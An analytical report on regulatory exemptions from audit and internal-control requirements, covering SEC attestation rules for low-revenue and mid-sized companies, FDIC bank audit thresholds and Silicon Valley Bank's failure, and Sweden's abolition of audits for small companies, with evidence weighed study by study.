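The act's main purpose was to bring more companies to the stock market. Dambra and colleagues (2015) found that listings increased, but they credited two other provisions, which let a company file its plans confidentially and sound out professional investors before committing to a listing. Congress could have passed both without changing the attestation requirement.

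### The low-revenue exemption of 2020

Cooley's *SEC Amends 'Accelerated Filer' Definition to Exempt Low-Revenue Smaller Reporting Companies* (2020) reports that in March 2020 the SEC voted three to one to stop requiring audits of controls at companies with less than $100 million in yearly revenue and a float below $700 million. The SEC estimated that 373 companies would be newly exempt. Of these, 78 were banks that would still need the audit under a separate banking rule, which left 295 without one. They had an average market value of about $205 million and together made up 0.2% of the value of the US stock market.

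The SEC set the revenue threshold for returning to the exemption at $80 million, 80% of the original threshold, so that companies would not keep switching back and forth. Twenty years of data supported the choice. With a single threshold of $700 million in market value for both entry and exit, 9.5% of the companies that newly crossed it would have dropped below and come back within two years. Setting the exit threshold at 80% cuts this to 4.7%. With a revenue threshold of $100 million, the same change cuts the share from 4.5% to 1.4%, so revenue makes a much steadier threshold than market value.

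The first argument for the exemption was the savings, which the SEC expected to be $210,000 a year per company (about $110,000 in audit fees and $100,000 in other costs). This amount is small relative to the average company's market value, but these companies on average lose money and have negative cash flow, so they cannot pay for compliance out of profits.

The SEC then argued that low-revenue companies have fewer chances to make accounting errors. Errors in recording revenue account for 10% to 20% of restatements and about 60% of frauds in financial reporting, and a company with no sales can't make them. Among attested companies between 2014 and 2018, 1.3% of those with revenue below $100 million restated because of revenue errors, compared with 3.3% of the others. The low-revenue companies also did better in most other categories, but slightly worse in one, the accounting for debt, warrants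 and similar securities.

Investors also seemed to rely less on these companies' accounts. Assets and liabilities explained 41% of the differences in market value among established low-revenue companies, compared with 59% among companies with more revenue. When a low-revenue company announced a material restatement, its shares fell by an average of 0.9% over two days, a drop that could be due to chance, compared with 3.3% for higher-revenue companies. A biotechnology company's value depends mainly on whether its drugs will work, which investors can't learn from its accounts.

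Allison Lee, the SEC commissioner who voted against the exemption, objected to a related chart in which share prices of low-revenue companies appear to rise after they disclose ineffective controls. Lee's *Statement on the Rollback of Auditor Attestation Requirements* argues that this result was odd enough to need more scrutiny, but that the analysis was new and the public had no chance to comment on it. The SEC did not claim that investors welcomed bad controls. The chart rested on only 170 disclosures, annual reports carry plenty of other news, and none of the average price changes differed reliably from zero, so the chart can't show that investors were indifferent either.

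### What the SEC expected to happen

The SEC forecast that the share of newly exempt companies with ineffective controls would eventually rise by 15 percentage points. It estimated this mainly by comparing low-revenue companies with and without attestations, then checked the result against the study by Ge, Koester and McVay, who found that 62.5% of exempt companies with reported weaknesses fixed them once attestation became compulsory. About 9% of attested companies still had ineffective controls. If these are the 37.5% that did not fix their weaknesses, the share without attestation would be 9% divided by 0.375, or 24%, which is 15 points higher.

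The forecasts for actual errors were much smaller. The SEC expected restatements of all kinds to rise by 2 percentage points, restatements for material errors by 0.5 points and fraud by 0.05 points. It then put a price on the damage, per company per year:

lost profits = 3.5% × 1.1% × $125 million ≈ $48,000

losses from fraud = 0.05% × 17% × $205 million × 75% ≈ $13,000

In the first line, 3.5% is the share of companies that, without an auditor's check, would wrongly call their controls effective, 1.1% is the profit those companies lose each year as a share of their assets, and $125 million is the average company's assets. In the second line, a fraud reduces a company's market value by 17% for each year the fraud lasts. Three-quarters of that is a real loss, such as legal costs and damaged reputation, and the rest is a correction of a price that was too high. The total is about $60,000 a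 year, compared with savings of $210,000.

The damage would have to be three and a half times as large as this estimate to cancel the savings. It could be, because the first line covers only companies that misreport their controls and leaves out any lost profits at the much larger number expected to let their controls weaken and disclose it. But the profit figure comes from a study of small companies in general, and the SEC thought the effect would be smaller at companies with simple accounts.

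### The warning from four accounting professors

The SEC made most of these calculations after criticism of its 2019 proposal. In a letter summarised by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Daniel Taylor, Mary Barth, Wayne Landsman and Joseph Schroeder had complained that the proposal estimated the cost of the audits but not their benefits. They said it counted restatements without accounting for their size and did not analyse fraud. They also thought the savings were trivial, at less than 0.1% of the average company's market value.

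They pointed to 11 companies that the proposal would exempt. In 2018 these companies announced restatements that removed over $65 million of reported profit, and their shareholders lost more than $294 million. The exemption would save only $75 million a year in total across the 358 companies then expected to benefit.

The SEC replied that the 11 companies had made their errors while they were subject to attestation. Comparing the full $294 million with the savings therefore assumes that restatements would double without attestation, and nobody had evidence of that. The professors had also grouped companies by their size when the restatements were announced, but at least one had revenue well over $100 million when it misreported, so it would not have been exempt then.

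This is a good answer to the $294 million figure, which also includes falls in share prices that had been too high. But the professors were right that a few large failures can outweigh many small savings. The SEC's estimate of fraud losses depends on an increase of one case a year for every 2,000 companies, which would be almost impossible to confirm among 295 companies.

### What happened after 2020

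The best evidence on the result comes from *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers from the Internal Control Audit*, a 2019 working paper that McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues revised in November 2024 to cover the amendment. They used a difference-in-differences design to compare companies below the new revenue threshold with companies just above it, which still had to obtain attestations.

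McCallen and colleagues looked at three outcomes: the material weaknesses that companies disclosed, the misstatements in their accounts, and their abnormal accruals. Abnormal accruals are the parts of reported profit that have not yet arrived as cash and that the company's business doesn't readily explain. Large ones can mean that managers are using their discretion to improve the figures. They found no evidence that the exempt companies had got worse on any of the three outcomes compared with companies just above the cutoff. Attestations did become much rarer among the companies that no longer needed them, so the exemption changed what auditors did.

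This design is better than that of most earlier comparisons of exempt and attested companies, because the two groups are similar in size and both had the duty before the change. The result also contradicts part of the SEC's forecast, which was more pessimistic. How reliable the result is depends on which outcome is measured.

Suppose a researcher compares 300 exempt companies with 300 just above the line, for four years before and after the change. If 3% of companies restate for a material error in a typical year, the estimated increase would have to be about 2 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. The SEC expected an increase of half a point. For restatements of all kinds, it would have to be just over 3 points, and the SEC expected 2. A study of this size would therefore probably miss the increase in errors even if the SEC's forecast was right.

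The same study is more informative about ineffective controls than about restatements, because ineffective controls are common and the forecast rise was large. It could detect a rise of about 3 points, or perhaps 6 after allowing for companies that report the same weakness year after year, so it would very likely have detected a rise of 15. The finding is therefore good evidence that disclosed weaknesses did not rise by anything close to 15 points in the first few years, but very little evidence about restatements.

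Results from the first few years may also make the exemption look better than later results would. The newly exempt companies had recent attestations and had already paid for the systems, procedures and training that attestation required. The SEC expected these improvements to fade gradually, and companies that had never had an attestation to make up a growing share of the group. By November 2024, only about four full years of accounts were available to examine, and the most recent would still have contained uncorrected errors.

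Undisclosed weaknesses would also cause the first outcome to understate the damage. Abnormal accruals help because researchers can calculate them even if no one admits an error, but they are only an indirect sign of poor accounts.

The comparison group may have been getting worse too. Among mid-sized companies, the share reporting ineffective controls averaged 8.9% from 2014 to 2018 and 15.7% from 2021 to 2024. Low-revenue companies left the group in 2020, but this probably doesn't explain the rise, since the SEC had found similar rates at low-revenue and higher-revenue companies in the group. So even if exempt companies did no worse than companies just over the line, both groups may have gotten worse, perhaps because of the pandemic, which began as the exemption took effect.

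### The 2026 proposal

The SEC's proposal of May 2026 would go much further by dividing listed companies into two main groups. Companies with a float of at least $2 billion that had been filing reports for at least five years would owe the full duties. All others would get nearly every relief that small and newly listed companies now have, for as long as they stayed outside the first group.

About 1,600 companies would no longer need the attestation, about 60% of those now subject to it. Of these, 964 are currently in the largest group, most with floats above $700 million. The 1,146 companies still covered would make up 19% of all companies but account for 93.5% of the market's total float. The SEC estimates the whole package would save companies $1.9 billion a year.

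Much of the reasoning behind the 2020 exemption does not apply to these companies. A company worth $1.5 billion may well have large revenues and complicated accounts that investors rely on. In 2019 the SEC considered exempting all companies with a float below $250 million. It expected ineffective controls to rise by 25 percentage points among the additional companies this would exempt, and found that companies below $250 million restated their accounts about as often as those above it. Low revenue, unlike low float, seemed to go with fewer errors, and the Commission chose the revenue threshold.

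The case for the 2026 proposal is instead that larger companies have more analysts, journalists and professional investors watching them, and report fewer weaknesses in their controls. The SEC concedes that these controls may be good partly because auditors have been testing them. If so, the low rate of weaknesses is a poor guide to how common they would be once the testing stopped.

The SEC's figures for 2021 to 2024 show that controls were ineffective at 5.2% of the largest companies, 15.7% of mid-sized ones and 41.8% of smaller exempt ones, which indicates how much controls can deteriorate. Exempt companies are also slower to fix them. Of those with ineffective controls in 2024, 69.1% had reported the same in each of the previous three years, compared with 29.7% of mid-sized companies and 11.1% of the largest. In 2019 the SEC charged four companies that had left their controls ineffective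 for seven to ten years, hoping to deter others, but long delays are still common.

If the 1,600 companies came to resemble today's exempt companies, about 520 more of them would have ineffective controls. That is close to a worst case, because today's exempt companies are much smaller. Emerging growth companies with floats above $250 million are a better comparison. Their rate of ineffective controls was 3.2 points higher than that of attested companies of similar size, which would mean about 50 more companies. The number is probably closer to 50 than to 520, since most of the 1,600 companies are well above $250 million. Neither figure includes weaknesses that managers fail to disclose.

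The restatement figures that follow in the proposal count only corrections of material errors.

| Year of the accounts restated | Emerging growth companies | Other smaller companies | Mid-sized companies | Largest companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31.4% | 4.6% | 3.9% | 1.7% |
| 2022 | 9.6% | 5.7% | 5.4% | 1.6% |
| 2023 | 7.9% | 6.0% | 5.0% | 1.5% |

The first figure reflects the wave of corrections by shell companies. Even after that wave passed, emerging growth companies restated more often than any other group.

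The proposal would move companies from both attested groups into the exempt one. Mid-sized companies restate their accounts three times as often as the largest, even though most of them have attestations. This could mean that attestation does little to improve their accounts, or that their accounts would be even worse without it.

### Georgiev's objections

Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, supports simpler categories but asked the SEC not to adopt the proposal in its current form. Congress designed emerging growth status to be temporary, with fixed conditions for when a company must leave it and take on full duties. Under the proposal, lighter duties would become the norm, applying to about 81% of listed companies. Georgiev doubts that Congress authorized the SEC to exempt most companies from rules written for listed companies in general.

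Georgiev also rejects the 93.5% figure as a measure of how well the proposal protects investors. Using it that way assumes that every investor holds a slice of the whole market and would hardly be affected by a failure at one smaller company. The standard in existing law is what an investor in a particular company needs to know. An audit of Microsoft's controls does not protect someone who has most of their savings in a company worth $1 billion.

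Another objection is that the five-year rule would exempt some large companies. When a large company lists one of its businesses separately (a spin-off), the new company starts with no reporting history. GE Vernova, a spin-off from General Electric, has a float of $144 billion, revenue of about $38 billion and some 75,000 employees. It already obtains an attestation but could stop under the proposal, because it has filed its own reports for less than five years. The same is true of GE HealthCare, which has a float of $34 billion, and of Reddit, which is not a spin-off but listed recently.

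Georgiev calls this "de-seasoning", meaning that the law treats a mature business as new again because its owner has changed its legal form. Future spin-offs of any size could go without attestations for at least five years. The argument that new companies need time to build their controls has some force for a spin-off, which may have to replace systems it shared with its parent, but not for a company that has already built its controls and passed an audit of them.

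This flaw would be easy to fix. Georgiev suggests that companies now in the largest group should keep their status, and that future spin-offs above a high threshold should have a much shorter wait. The SEC could make both changes and still keep the $2 billion line. The objection to that line is harder to answer, because it depends on whether lower costs would bring more companies to the stock market. Georgiev considers the evidence mixed at best. The SEC itself cites a study by Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), which found that regulatory costs explain only a small part of the fall in the number of listed companies.

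The proposal was still awaiting a decision at the end of October 2026, and the SEC had not issued a final rule.

### Why few exempt companies buy an attestation

The SEC expects some of the newly exempt companies to keep their attestations voluntarily, but experience suggests that most would not. Fewer than 6% of exempt companies had an attestation in 2024, and McCallen and colleagues found that companies exempted in 2020 rarely kept theirs.

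The second finding is more telling because the companies released in 2020 had already paid to document their controls, a first-time cost that alone might deter a company whose controls have never been audited. They also knew what the audits were worth to them, so when they stopped, they were judging that another year's attestation was not worth the fee.

Company insiders surveyed in 2008 and 2009 had sounded more positive. Those who answered a question comparing benefits and costs said the benefits were greater, especially once they had gained experience. But fewer people answered that question than the others, and they had nothing at stake in their answers.

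The low take-up is good evidence that most managers of exempt companies expect to gain less from an attestation than it costs. It is weaker evidence that shareholders would also gain less than the cost, since managers may not want the scrutiny. More than nine in ten exempt companies have no attestation, so investors have little reason to be suspicious of a company without one.

Low take-up also doesn't measure how audits benefit people outside the company. For example, reliable accounts at one company help investors judge its competitors. One study that the SEC cites found that exempting small companies from Section 404 reduced takeovers of them, perhaps because buyers had less reason to trust their accounts. A company deciding whether to pay for an audit has little reason to consider these effects, so lawmakers might require audits even if hardly any company would choose to buy one.

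## Small and mid-sized banks given lighter rules

When a listed company publishes wrong accounts, its shareholders bear most of the loss. A bank's failure also hurts its depositors, the firms that borrow from it and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays each depositor up to $250,000 from a fund that other banks pay into. Insured depositors have little reason to check how a bank uses their money, so its owners can make risky loans, keep the gains and leave part of any loss to the fund. In Bradford's formula, a rule that prevents bank failures is likely to have a larger b than one that only prevents accounting errors. If the two rules cost the same, the rule against failures should have the lower threshold.

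Bank failures are also easier to count than accounting errors, because a bank that cannot pay its depositors has to close even if no one has tested its controls.

### The deposit insurer's audit rule

In 1991, eleven years before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, Congress told the FDIC to require yearly audits of larger insured banks. The resulting rule, Part 363, applies to any insured bank whose total assets reach a threshold, even if the bank has no listed shares or is exempt under securities law. This separate rule kept 78 banks under audit when the SEC exempted low-revenue companies in 2020.

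Part 363 sets two size thresholds. Banks above the lower one must file audited accounts and a management report on whether they obeyed certain laws. Banks above the upper one must also file a management assessment of their financial controls and an auditor's attestation, much as larger listed companies do.

Congress let the FDIC choose the threshold, as long as it was at least $150 million. The FDIC set it at $500 million in 1993, so the rules covered about 1,000 of the 14,000 insured banks and 75% of the industry's assets. More than 96% of the covered banks already had an outside audit of their accounts, so for most of them the new work was on controls.

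The rule seems to have improved banks' accounts. *How Does Internal Control Regulation Affect Financial Reporting?*, by Altamuro and Beatty, used a difference-in-differences design with exempt banks as one comparison group. At covered banks, the sums set aside for bad loans became more accurate, profits became a better guide to future cash flows, and fewer banks reported results that just beat a benchmark. A 2010 article from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology cautions that other parts of the 1991 act may explain the improvement. For example, the act also strengthened regulators' powers over banks short of capital. But those powers covered exempt banks too, so they would explain the difference only if they affected large banks more.

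### The 2005 exemption and the financial crisis

In November 2005 the FDIC raised the threshold for the two control duties to $1 billion and left the audit threshold at $500 million. It argued that compliance had become more costly, especially for small banks without listed shares, and that inflation and mergers had extended the rule to 1,150 banks. The change exempted roughly 550 banks from the control duties less than three years before the financial crisis, while about 600 banks, with 86% of the industry's assets, remained covered.

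Jin, Kanagaretnam and Lobo (2013), in *Unintended consequences of the increased asset threshold for FDICIA internal controls*, studied banks whose assets grew from between $100 million and $500 million before the change to between $500 million and $1 billion within two years after it. Under the old threshold, these banks would have had to start assessing their controls and paying for attestations. The researchers expected them to make riskier loans and therefore fail more often in the crisis, and the banks did fail more often than those in two control samples. The effect was smaller for banks audited by one of the four largest audit firms or by a banking specialist. Perhaps a good auditor makes up for some of the missing scrutiny, though safer banks may also be more likely to hire one.

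The main difficulty is that every one of these banks had grown quickly. An earlier version of the study, *Unintended Consequences of the Increased Asset Threshold for FDICIA Internal Controls*, reports that they did so by making very risky loans. Such banks were likely to fail in 2008 with or without an audit of their internal controls, so the result depends on how closely the comparison banks matched their growth. But the exemption may have caused some of that growth. A bank that must prove its controls work once it reaches $500 million in assets may grow more slowly or stay below that size. In that case, comparing only banks that grew equally fast would understate the harm.

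The control duties had also never applied to these banks. The study therefore measures the effect of exempting growing banks before they have to comply, and is less informative about the 550 banks that could stop complying. Bank examiners may also have become stricter once they could no longer rely on an auditor's work. If so, the exemption would have done more damage in an industry without examiners.

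In a sample of 1,138 banks, those that had to comply with the control rules had steadier profits and interest margins before the crisis. They also had safer Z-scores, which measure how far a bank's profits would have to fall, relative to their usual swings, to wipe out its capital. During the crisis, fewer of them failed or got into trouble. Covered banks are larger than exempt ones, though, which weakens the comparison.

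Even a small increase in bank failures would matter. Suppose, with invented figures, that the control duties cost a bank $200,000 a year and that the failure of a bank with $750 million in assets costs the insurance fund $150 million. Exempting 550 banks then saves $110 million a year, and about three extra failures every four years would cancel the saving. That is one extra failure a year for every 750 banks. Nobody could detect so small an increase in calm times, but the study was possible because so many banks failed at once during the crisis.

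### Higher thresholds from 2026

The FDIC raised both thresholds again in a rule that took effect in January 2026.

| Duty | Old threshold | New threshold | Banks covered before | Banks covered after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audited accounts | $500 million | $1 billion | 1,802 | 1,024 |
| Management assessment and auditor attestation | $1 billion | $5 billion | 1,024 | 297 |

The change probably released most of the 78 banks that had stayed under audit in 2020, because a bank with less than $100 million in revenue rarely has $5 billion in assets.

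*Final Rule regarding Adjusting and Indexing Part 363* (Billingsley, 2025) gives inflation as the main reason for raising the thresholds. A fixed dollar threshold gradually catches banks that have not grown in real terms, so from October 2027 the FDIC will adjust its thresholds for consumer prices every two years. Inflation can justify the new audit threshold, because prices have slightly more than doubled since 1993. It cannot fully justify the new threshold for control duties, because $1 billion in 2005 was worth about $1.6 billion in 2025 money, a third of that threshold.

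The FDIC justified that increase differently, arguing that the control duties should cover about 7% of banks, as they did in 1993 and 2005. The CSBS, which represents state bank supervisors, had complained that 23% of banks were now above $1 billion. The 7% target is hard to defend as a measure of risk, because the number of banks it covers depends on how many small banks have merged or closed. The number of insured banks has fallen from 14,000 to about 4,500, so the same percentage now means 297 banks instead of 1,000.

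The FDIC also notes that banks with more than $5 billion in assets hold 89% of the industry's assets. Georgiev objected to a similar figure in the SEC's 2026 proposal because few investors invest in the whole market. That objection is weaker here because the insurance fund bears losses from every bank.

Some commenters warned that banks without an audit might file unreliable quarterly reports, which the FDIC uses to judge their condition. The FDIC was concerned enough about this to reject requests for a $10 billion threshold for control duties. In *Comment for RIN 3064-AG15*, Konopasek argued on behalf of the accounting firm CBIZ that the threshold increase could weaken controls at growing banks. Accountants have an interest in more audits, but Jin and colleagues did find this kind of bank to be at risk.

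Many exempt banks will probably keep their ordinary audits. In March 2025, 52% of banks not subject to Part 363 were audited, though some states require it.

### The 2018 law and Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) was hundreds of times larger than the banks in the study of the 2005 change, and its relief concerned capital, cash reserves and supervision instead of audits. After the 2008 crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required stricter standards for banking groups with at least $50 billion in assets. A 2018 law raised that threshold to $250 billion but allowed the Federal Reserve (the Fed) to apply the standards to groups above $100 billion. In 2019 the Fed sorted large banks into four categories with different duties. SVB entered the category with the lightest duties in 2021, and long transition periods delayed several of them.

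Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) took deposits mainly from technology companies and invested much of the money in long-term bonds. Its assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value, and customers began to withdraw money. On March 8, 2023, SVB announced a $1.8 billion loss from selling securities and said it needed new capital. Its deposits were 94% uninsured, so customers had good reason to leave quickly. They withdrew more than $40 billion on March 9, and managers expected to lose another $100 billion on March 10. California's regulator closed the bank that day. Federal officials then protected deposits above the $250,000 insurance limit.

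In April 2023, the Federal Reserve, which had supervised SVB, published a review comparing the rules that applied to the bank with those it would have faced without the 2018 law and the changes that followed.

| | Rules that applied to SVB | Rules without the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Liquidity coverage ratio | Not yet required | At least 100%; SVB was at 91% in December 2022 and 83% in February 2023 |
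| Capital ratio at the end of 2022 | 12.1%, leaving out unrealised bond losses | 10.4%, counting losses on bonds available for sale |
| First stress test by the Fed | 2024 | 2020 |
| Bank's own tests of its cash reserves | Every quarter | Every month |

The liquidity coverage ratio compares what a bank could quickly turn into cash with what it might have to pay out:

liquidity coverage ratio = easily sold assets / net cash outflow expected in a 30-day crisis

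SVB would have needed about $14 billion more in easily sold assets to reach 100% in February 2023. That is a third of what depositors withdrew in one day, so the extra assets would not have stopped the run once it began.

The case against the lighter rules is stronger for the year before SVB failed. Under the stricter rules, SVB would have had to publish its ratio every quarter, and the ratio would have been below 100% in each of the 12 months to February 2023. Investors and supervisors would have seen the problem while the bank could still raise capital or change its mix of assets. The Fed's stress tests would also have started three years before the failure, though the Fed says only that they might have helped.

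The old rules imposed the full ratio on banks with $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure. SVB qualified only through its foreign exposure, and the Fed concedes that the bank might have kept this below $10 billion and so avoided the full ratio. SVB would also have met the reduced ratio that applies to some mid-sized banks. The capital rule would probably have made less difference, because 10.4% was still well above the minimum. The rule also ignored losses on bonds that the bank planned to hold until they matured, which were most of its bonds.

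### Managers and slow supervisors

The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* puts SVB's directors and managers first among the causes of the bank's failure. They removed protection against rising interest rates and, when the bank's internal measures showed too much risk, changed the assumptions used in those measures. The Fed concedes that stricter rules "may not have prevented the firm's failure", though it thinks they would have made the bank stronger.

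Supervisors were also slow to act. They noted weaknesses in how SVB managed interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but made no formal finding until November 2022. They were still preparing to lower SVB's rating when the bank failed. The Fed partly blamed the move to lighter regulation, which had put more emphasis on reducing the burden on banks and required supervisors to gather more evidence before acting.

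Newell (2023), a lawyer and fellow at the Bank Policy Institute who testified in a personal capacity, rejects that explanation in *Testimony of Jeremy R. Newell*. He argues that supervisors were assertive enough but concentrated on procedures and minor risks. They also knew that SVB was breaking liquidity and risk-management standards that did apply to it, and did not enforce them. Kupiec (2023) told a Senate committee that the bank's condition was obvious from its ordinary regulatory filings, without any stress test or liquidity ratio.

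Both arguments weaken the case for more reporting, since supervisors already had the information and did little with it. They are less persuasive against requirements to hold more capital or liquid assets, which would have changed the bank's finances as well as what supervisors knew. A published ratio with a fixed minimum is also harder for a hesitant supervisor to ignore.

In September 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, presented the first findings of a review by the consulting firm Starling. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) reports that, according to the review, Fed staff knew or should have known of SVB's weaknesses by March 2022 but thought it personally safer to do nothing than to risk a mistake. Bowman said the 2018 law's mandate for lighter rules had not caused the delays. Her claim would contradict part of the Fed's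 2023 account, but it does not address whether SVB held too little capital and cash because of the lighter rules.

The new review is also hard to assess because the Fed has not released it. *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) describes the first findings as an assessment of three earlier government reviews. The new review's independence is in dispute too. Senators point out in a letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) that Bowman voted for the 2019 changes and that Randal Quarles, then the Fed's head of supervision, designed them. Quarles has done work for Starling, according to American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*. The earlier review also had a conflict of interest, because Fed staff were judging their own institution.

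Estimating how much the 2018 law raised risk requires evidence from more than one failed bank. Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz (2022) compared 91 banking groups from 2015 to early 2020 and found that large banks released from some of the rules took more risk. These banks also earned higher profits and spent less on compliance. How much extra risk they took depended on their internal governance. The data end three years before SVB collapsed, so they cover only the risk banks took before interest rates rose.

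## Small private companies in the Nordic countries released from audits

Exempt listed companies in the United States still have auditors for their accounts, and exempt banks still have examiners. Sweden went further in 2010 and let most small private companies go without an auditor. The owner of such a company usually runs it, so an audit matters less to shareholders than to lenders, suppliers and the state.

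A Swedish auditor examines the accounts and how the directors have managed the company. The auditor also checks that the company has filed its tax returns and paid its taxes on time, sends critical reports to the Tax Agency and tells the authorities about suspected crimes. From 1983 every new company had to have a qualified auditor, because parliament wanted to curb tax fraud. The Swedish National Audit Office (Riksrevisionen) examined the end of that requirement for small companies in *Avskaffandet av revisionsplikten för små aktiebolag* (2017).

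### What the reform promised and saved

Since November 2010, a Swedish company has needed an auditor only if it exceeds at least two of three limits for two years in a row. The limits are three employees, 1.5 million kronor (SEK) in total assets and SEK 3 million in sales. A new company needs no auditor in its first two years, whatever its size. About 250,000 companies, 70% of all limited companies, qualified for the exemption immediately.

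The government expected 40% of the exempt companies, about 100,000, to drop the audit eventually. At an average fee of SEK 14,000, they would save SEK 1.4 billion a year. The government also expected to lose SEK 1.3 billion a year in tax, almost as much as the companies would save. The two amounts are not equivalent, because other taxpayers have to make up for unpaid tax, while an audit uses an accountant's time. The government also hoped that companies with less paperwork would grow faster and hire more people.

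By the end of 2015, 60% of eligible companies (about 175,000) had dropped the audit. Riksrevisionen estimates that each saved about SEK 10,000 a year in fees, or just under 1% of its sales, for a total of SEK 1.75 billion a year. The estimate relies on data from FAR, the auditors' trade association. Companies that kept their auditors also gained a little, because audit prices stopped rising. By 2016, audit prices were about 10% lower than if they had kept pace with prices for legal and bookkeeping services.

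### Slower growth without an auditor

Companies that dropped the audit in 2011 grew by an average of 2.1% a year, while those that kept it grew by 5.4%. This comparison is almost useless for measuring the reform's effect, because the two groups had already begun to diverge in 2009.

Riksrevisionen matched each company that dropped the audit with one or more companies in the same industry that had kept it and had developed similarly up to 2010. It then applied difference-in-differences to the matched groups of about 11,000 companies in total. Companies that dropped the audit had about 5% lower sales in the first year than those that kept it, and almost 10% lower sales after four years. They also had about 9% fewer employees and paid nearly 7% less corporate tax over the five years from 2011. Their profit margins were similar, as was the share that survived to 2015 (84%, against 85% of those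 that kept the audit).

A saving worth 1% of sales should have raised margins by about one percentage point. But margins vary so much among small companies, with a standard deviation of 33 points in the wider data, that a comparison of this size could easily miss such a rise.

The audit office favors tax evasion as the explanation for the slower growth. An owner can hide sales and costs in the same proportion, which makes the company look smaller without changing its profit margin. Suppose a salon has sales of SEK 1 million and costs of SEK 900,000. If it leaves a tenth of each out of its books, its reported profit falls from SEK 100,000 to SEK 90,000, but its margin is still 10%. An auditor would make this riskier. The immediate drop in sales and the unchanged margins both fit this explanation.

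They also fit a company that really is doing less business. An owner who plans to retire may take fewer customers and cancel the audit in the same year. An owner who expects to outgrow the size limits soon has little reason to cancel the audit, since the company would have to hire an auditor again. Matching companies on past growth can't remove these differences, because they come from what owners expect to happen next.

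Riksrevisionen thought it unlikely that most of the companies had lowered their ambitions just as they dropped the audit. But a small minority could account for the whole first-year gap of 5%. If one company in ten halved its sales and the rest carried on as before, average sales would fall by that much. Some of the comparison companies probably dropped their audits after 2011, which would instead make any real effect look smaller.

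The American studies of the $75 million and $100 million thresholds compared companies by whether the law exempted them. The Swedish study used a weaker design, comparing companies by whether their owners chose to keep the audit. It also had to exclude companies founded after the reform because they had no earlier records to match, although these companies opted out of audits most often.

Whether an audit would recover more than its fee depends on what explains the growth gap. A tenth of sales is about SEK 100,000 at a typical company without an audit. If the company is hiding those sales, the state loses up to SEK 25,000 in value added tax alone, less any tax the company would have reclaimed on hidden purchases. That loss could well exceed the SEK 10,000 audit fee. If the owner has instead chosen to work less, an audit would recover no tax.

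### Errors in the accounts

Every limited company in Sweden has to file its accounts with the Companies Registration Office, which checks that the required parts are there. The share of filings it sent back for correction rose from about 6% before the reform to almost 9%. Typical faults were a missing signature, note or income statement. Staff said the errors were most common at new companies without auditors. Before the reform, the office had also sent its correction notices to the company's auditor, who often helped correct the errors.

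This is better evidence than a count of restatements, because the registry looks for the same faults whether or not a company has an auditor. But the published rate covers audited and unaudited companies together. The government later pointed this out and added that the rate had fallen between 2016 and 2017.

Wrong figures matter more than missing signatures, but there is less evidence about them. The credit agency UC found about 4,000 sets of accounts with faulty totals in 2016, up from about 2,500 in 2015. That rise came five years after the reform, so something else may have contributed. The registry had stopped checking whether balance sheets added up, and it registered accounts even when staff noticed that they did not. Lenders and investigators relied on these figures.

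Nobody enforced the size limits either. Riksrevisionen found that about 5,400 companies had illegally gone without an audit at some point between 2011 and 2015, though most had an auditor again the following year.

### Tax control and crime

After the reform, the number of critical audit reports the Tax Agency received fell from about 5,000 a year to about 1,500. The number of audits fell by at most about half, so companies with something to criticise seem to have been more likely than others to drop them. Auditors had also sent the Economic Crime Authority about 300 reports of suspected crimes a year, and these almost stopped. The authority has no complete statistics, and the exemption alone can hardly explain such a steep fall, since more than 100,000 eligible companies and all the larger ones still had auditors. But its investigators now learn of many crimes only from the administrator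 after a company has gone bankrupt, when the money is often gone.

Hairdressers, beauty salons and similar businesses, which take a lot of cash, were the most likely to drop the audit, at 77%. The authorities regard several such trades as prone to tax fraud. However, 69% of health care companies and 67% of programming companies also dropped it, so a high rate does not by itself indicate bad intentions.

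The Economic Crime Authority studied 325 reports of crime in limited companies from two months of 2015. It judged that 45% of the companies had been used as tools for crime, and found that those without an auditor were much more likely to have been set up for that purpose. Fraudsters will naturally avoid having an auditor if they can, so this finding does not show how many frauds an audit would have prevented. The authority's staff blamed the increase in company crime more on other Swedish reforms of the time, such as halving the capital needed to start a company and making it easier to register for business tax.

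The government had tried to make up for the lost audits by giving the Tax Agency SEK 40 million a year and a new power to inspect a company's records before it filed a return. The agency used this power on fewer than 2.5% of new limited companies, and those it inspected later made as many errors in their returns as those it did not. It also declined to treat a missing auditor as a warning sign when choosing whom to inspect. Its staff argued that most unpaid tax comes from things that never enter the books, such as undeclared wages. If they are right, audits would not find much of it.

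### The verdict and the government's reply

Riksrevisionen concluded that the reform had done more harm than good and recommended making audits compulsory again. It conceded that nobody knew whether economic crime had increased. It also put no monetary value on the harm, so it was weighing a measured saving of SEK 1.75 billion a year against losses of unknown size. There is strong evidence that the authorities lost information, but the evidence that companies evaded more tax as a result is suggestive at best.

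The government rejected the recommendation in March 2018. Regeringen's *Riksrevisionens rapport om avskaffandet av revisionsplikten för små aktiebolag* (2018) calls slower growth a weak indicator of tax evasion and says that a firmer answer would need a fuller analysis with more controls. It also objects that Sweden had too few auditors to bring back the audit requirement quickly, and that most EU countries exempted far larger companies. The government preferred a new digital filing service that would catch wrong totals automatically. It also turned down parliament's request to consider exempting more companies.

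### Norway and Denmark

In 2015 the Swedish Tax Agency suggested inspecting a random sample of the companies affected. Norway released small companies from audits in 2011, and its tax directorate did something similar, inspecting a representative sample of 2,117 companies. Downing and Langli (2019) used the results in *Audit exemptions and compliance with tax and accounting regulations* to score how well each company followed tax and accounting rules. They found that compliance could fall after a company dropped its audit, but companies that hired outside accountants or auditors to prepare their yearly accounts complied as well as before.

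Inspectors can find a fault whether or not the company has an auditor, so this is a more direct test than reported sales. But owners chose whether to drop the audit and whether to pay for an accountant, and careful owners may do better in any case. Even so, the finding suggests that when small companies drop the audit, much of what they lose is help with bookkeeping, which they can buy elsewhere.

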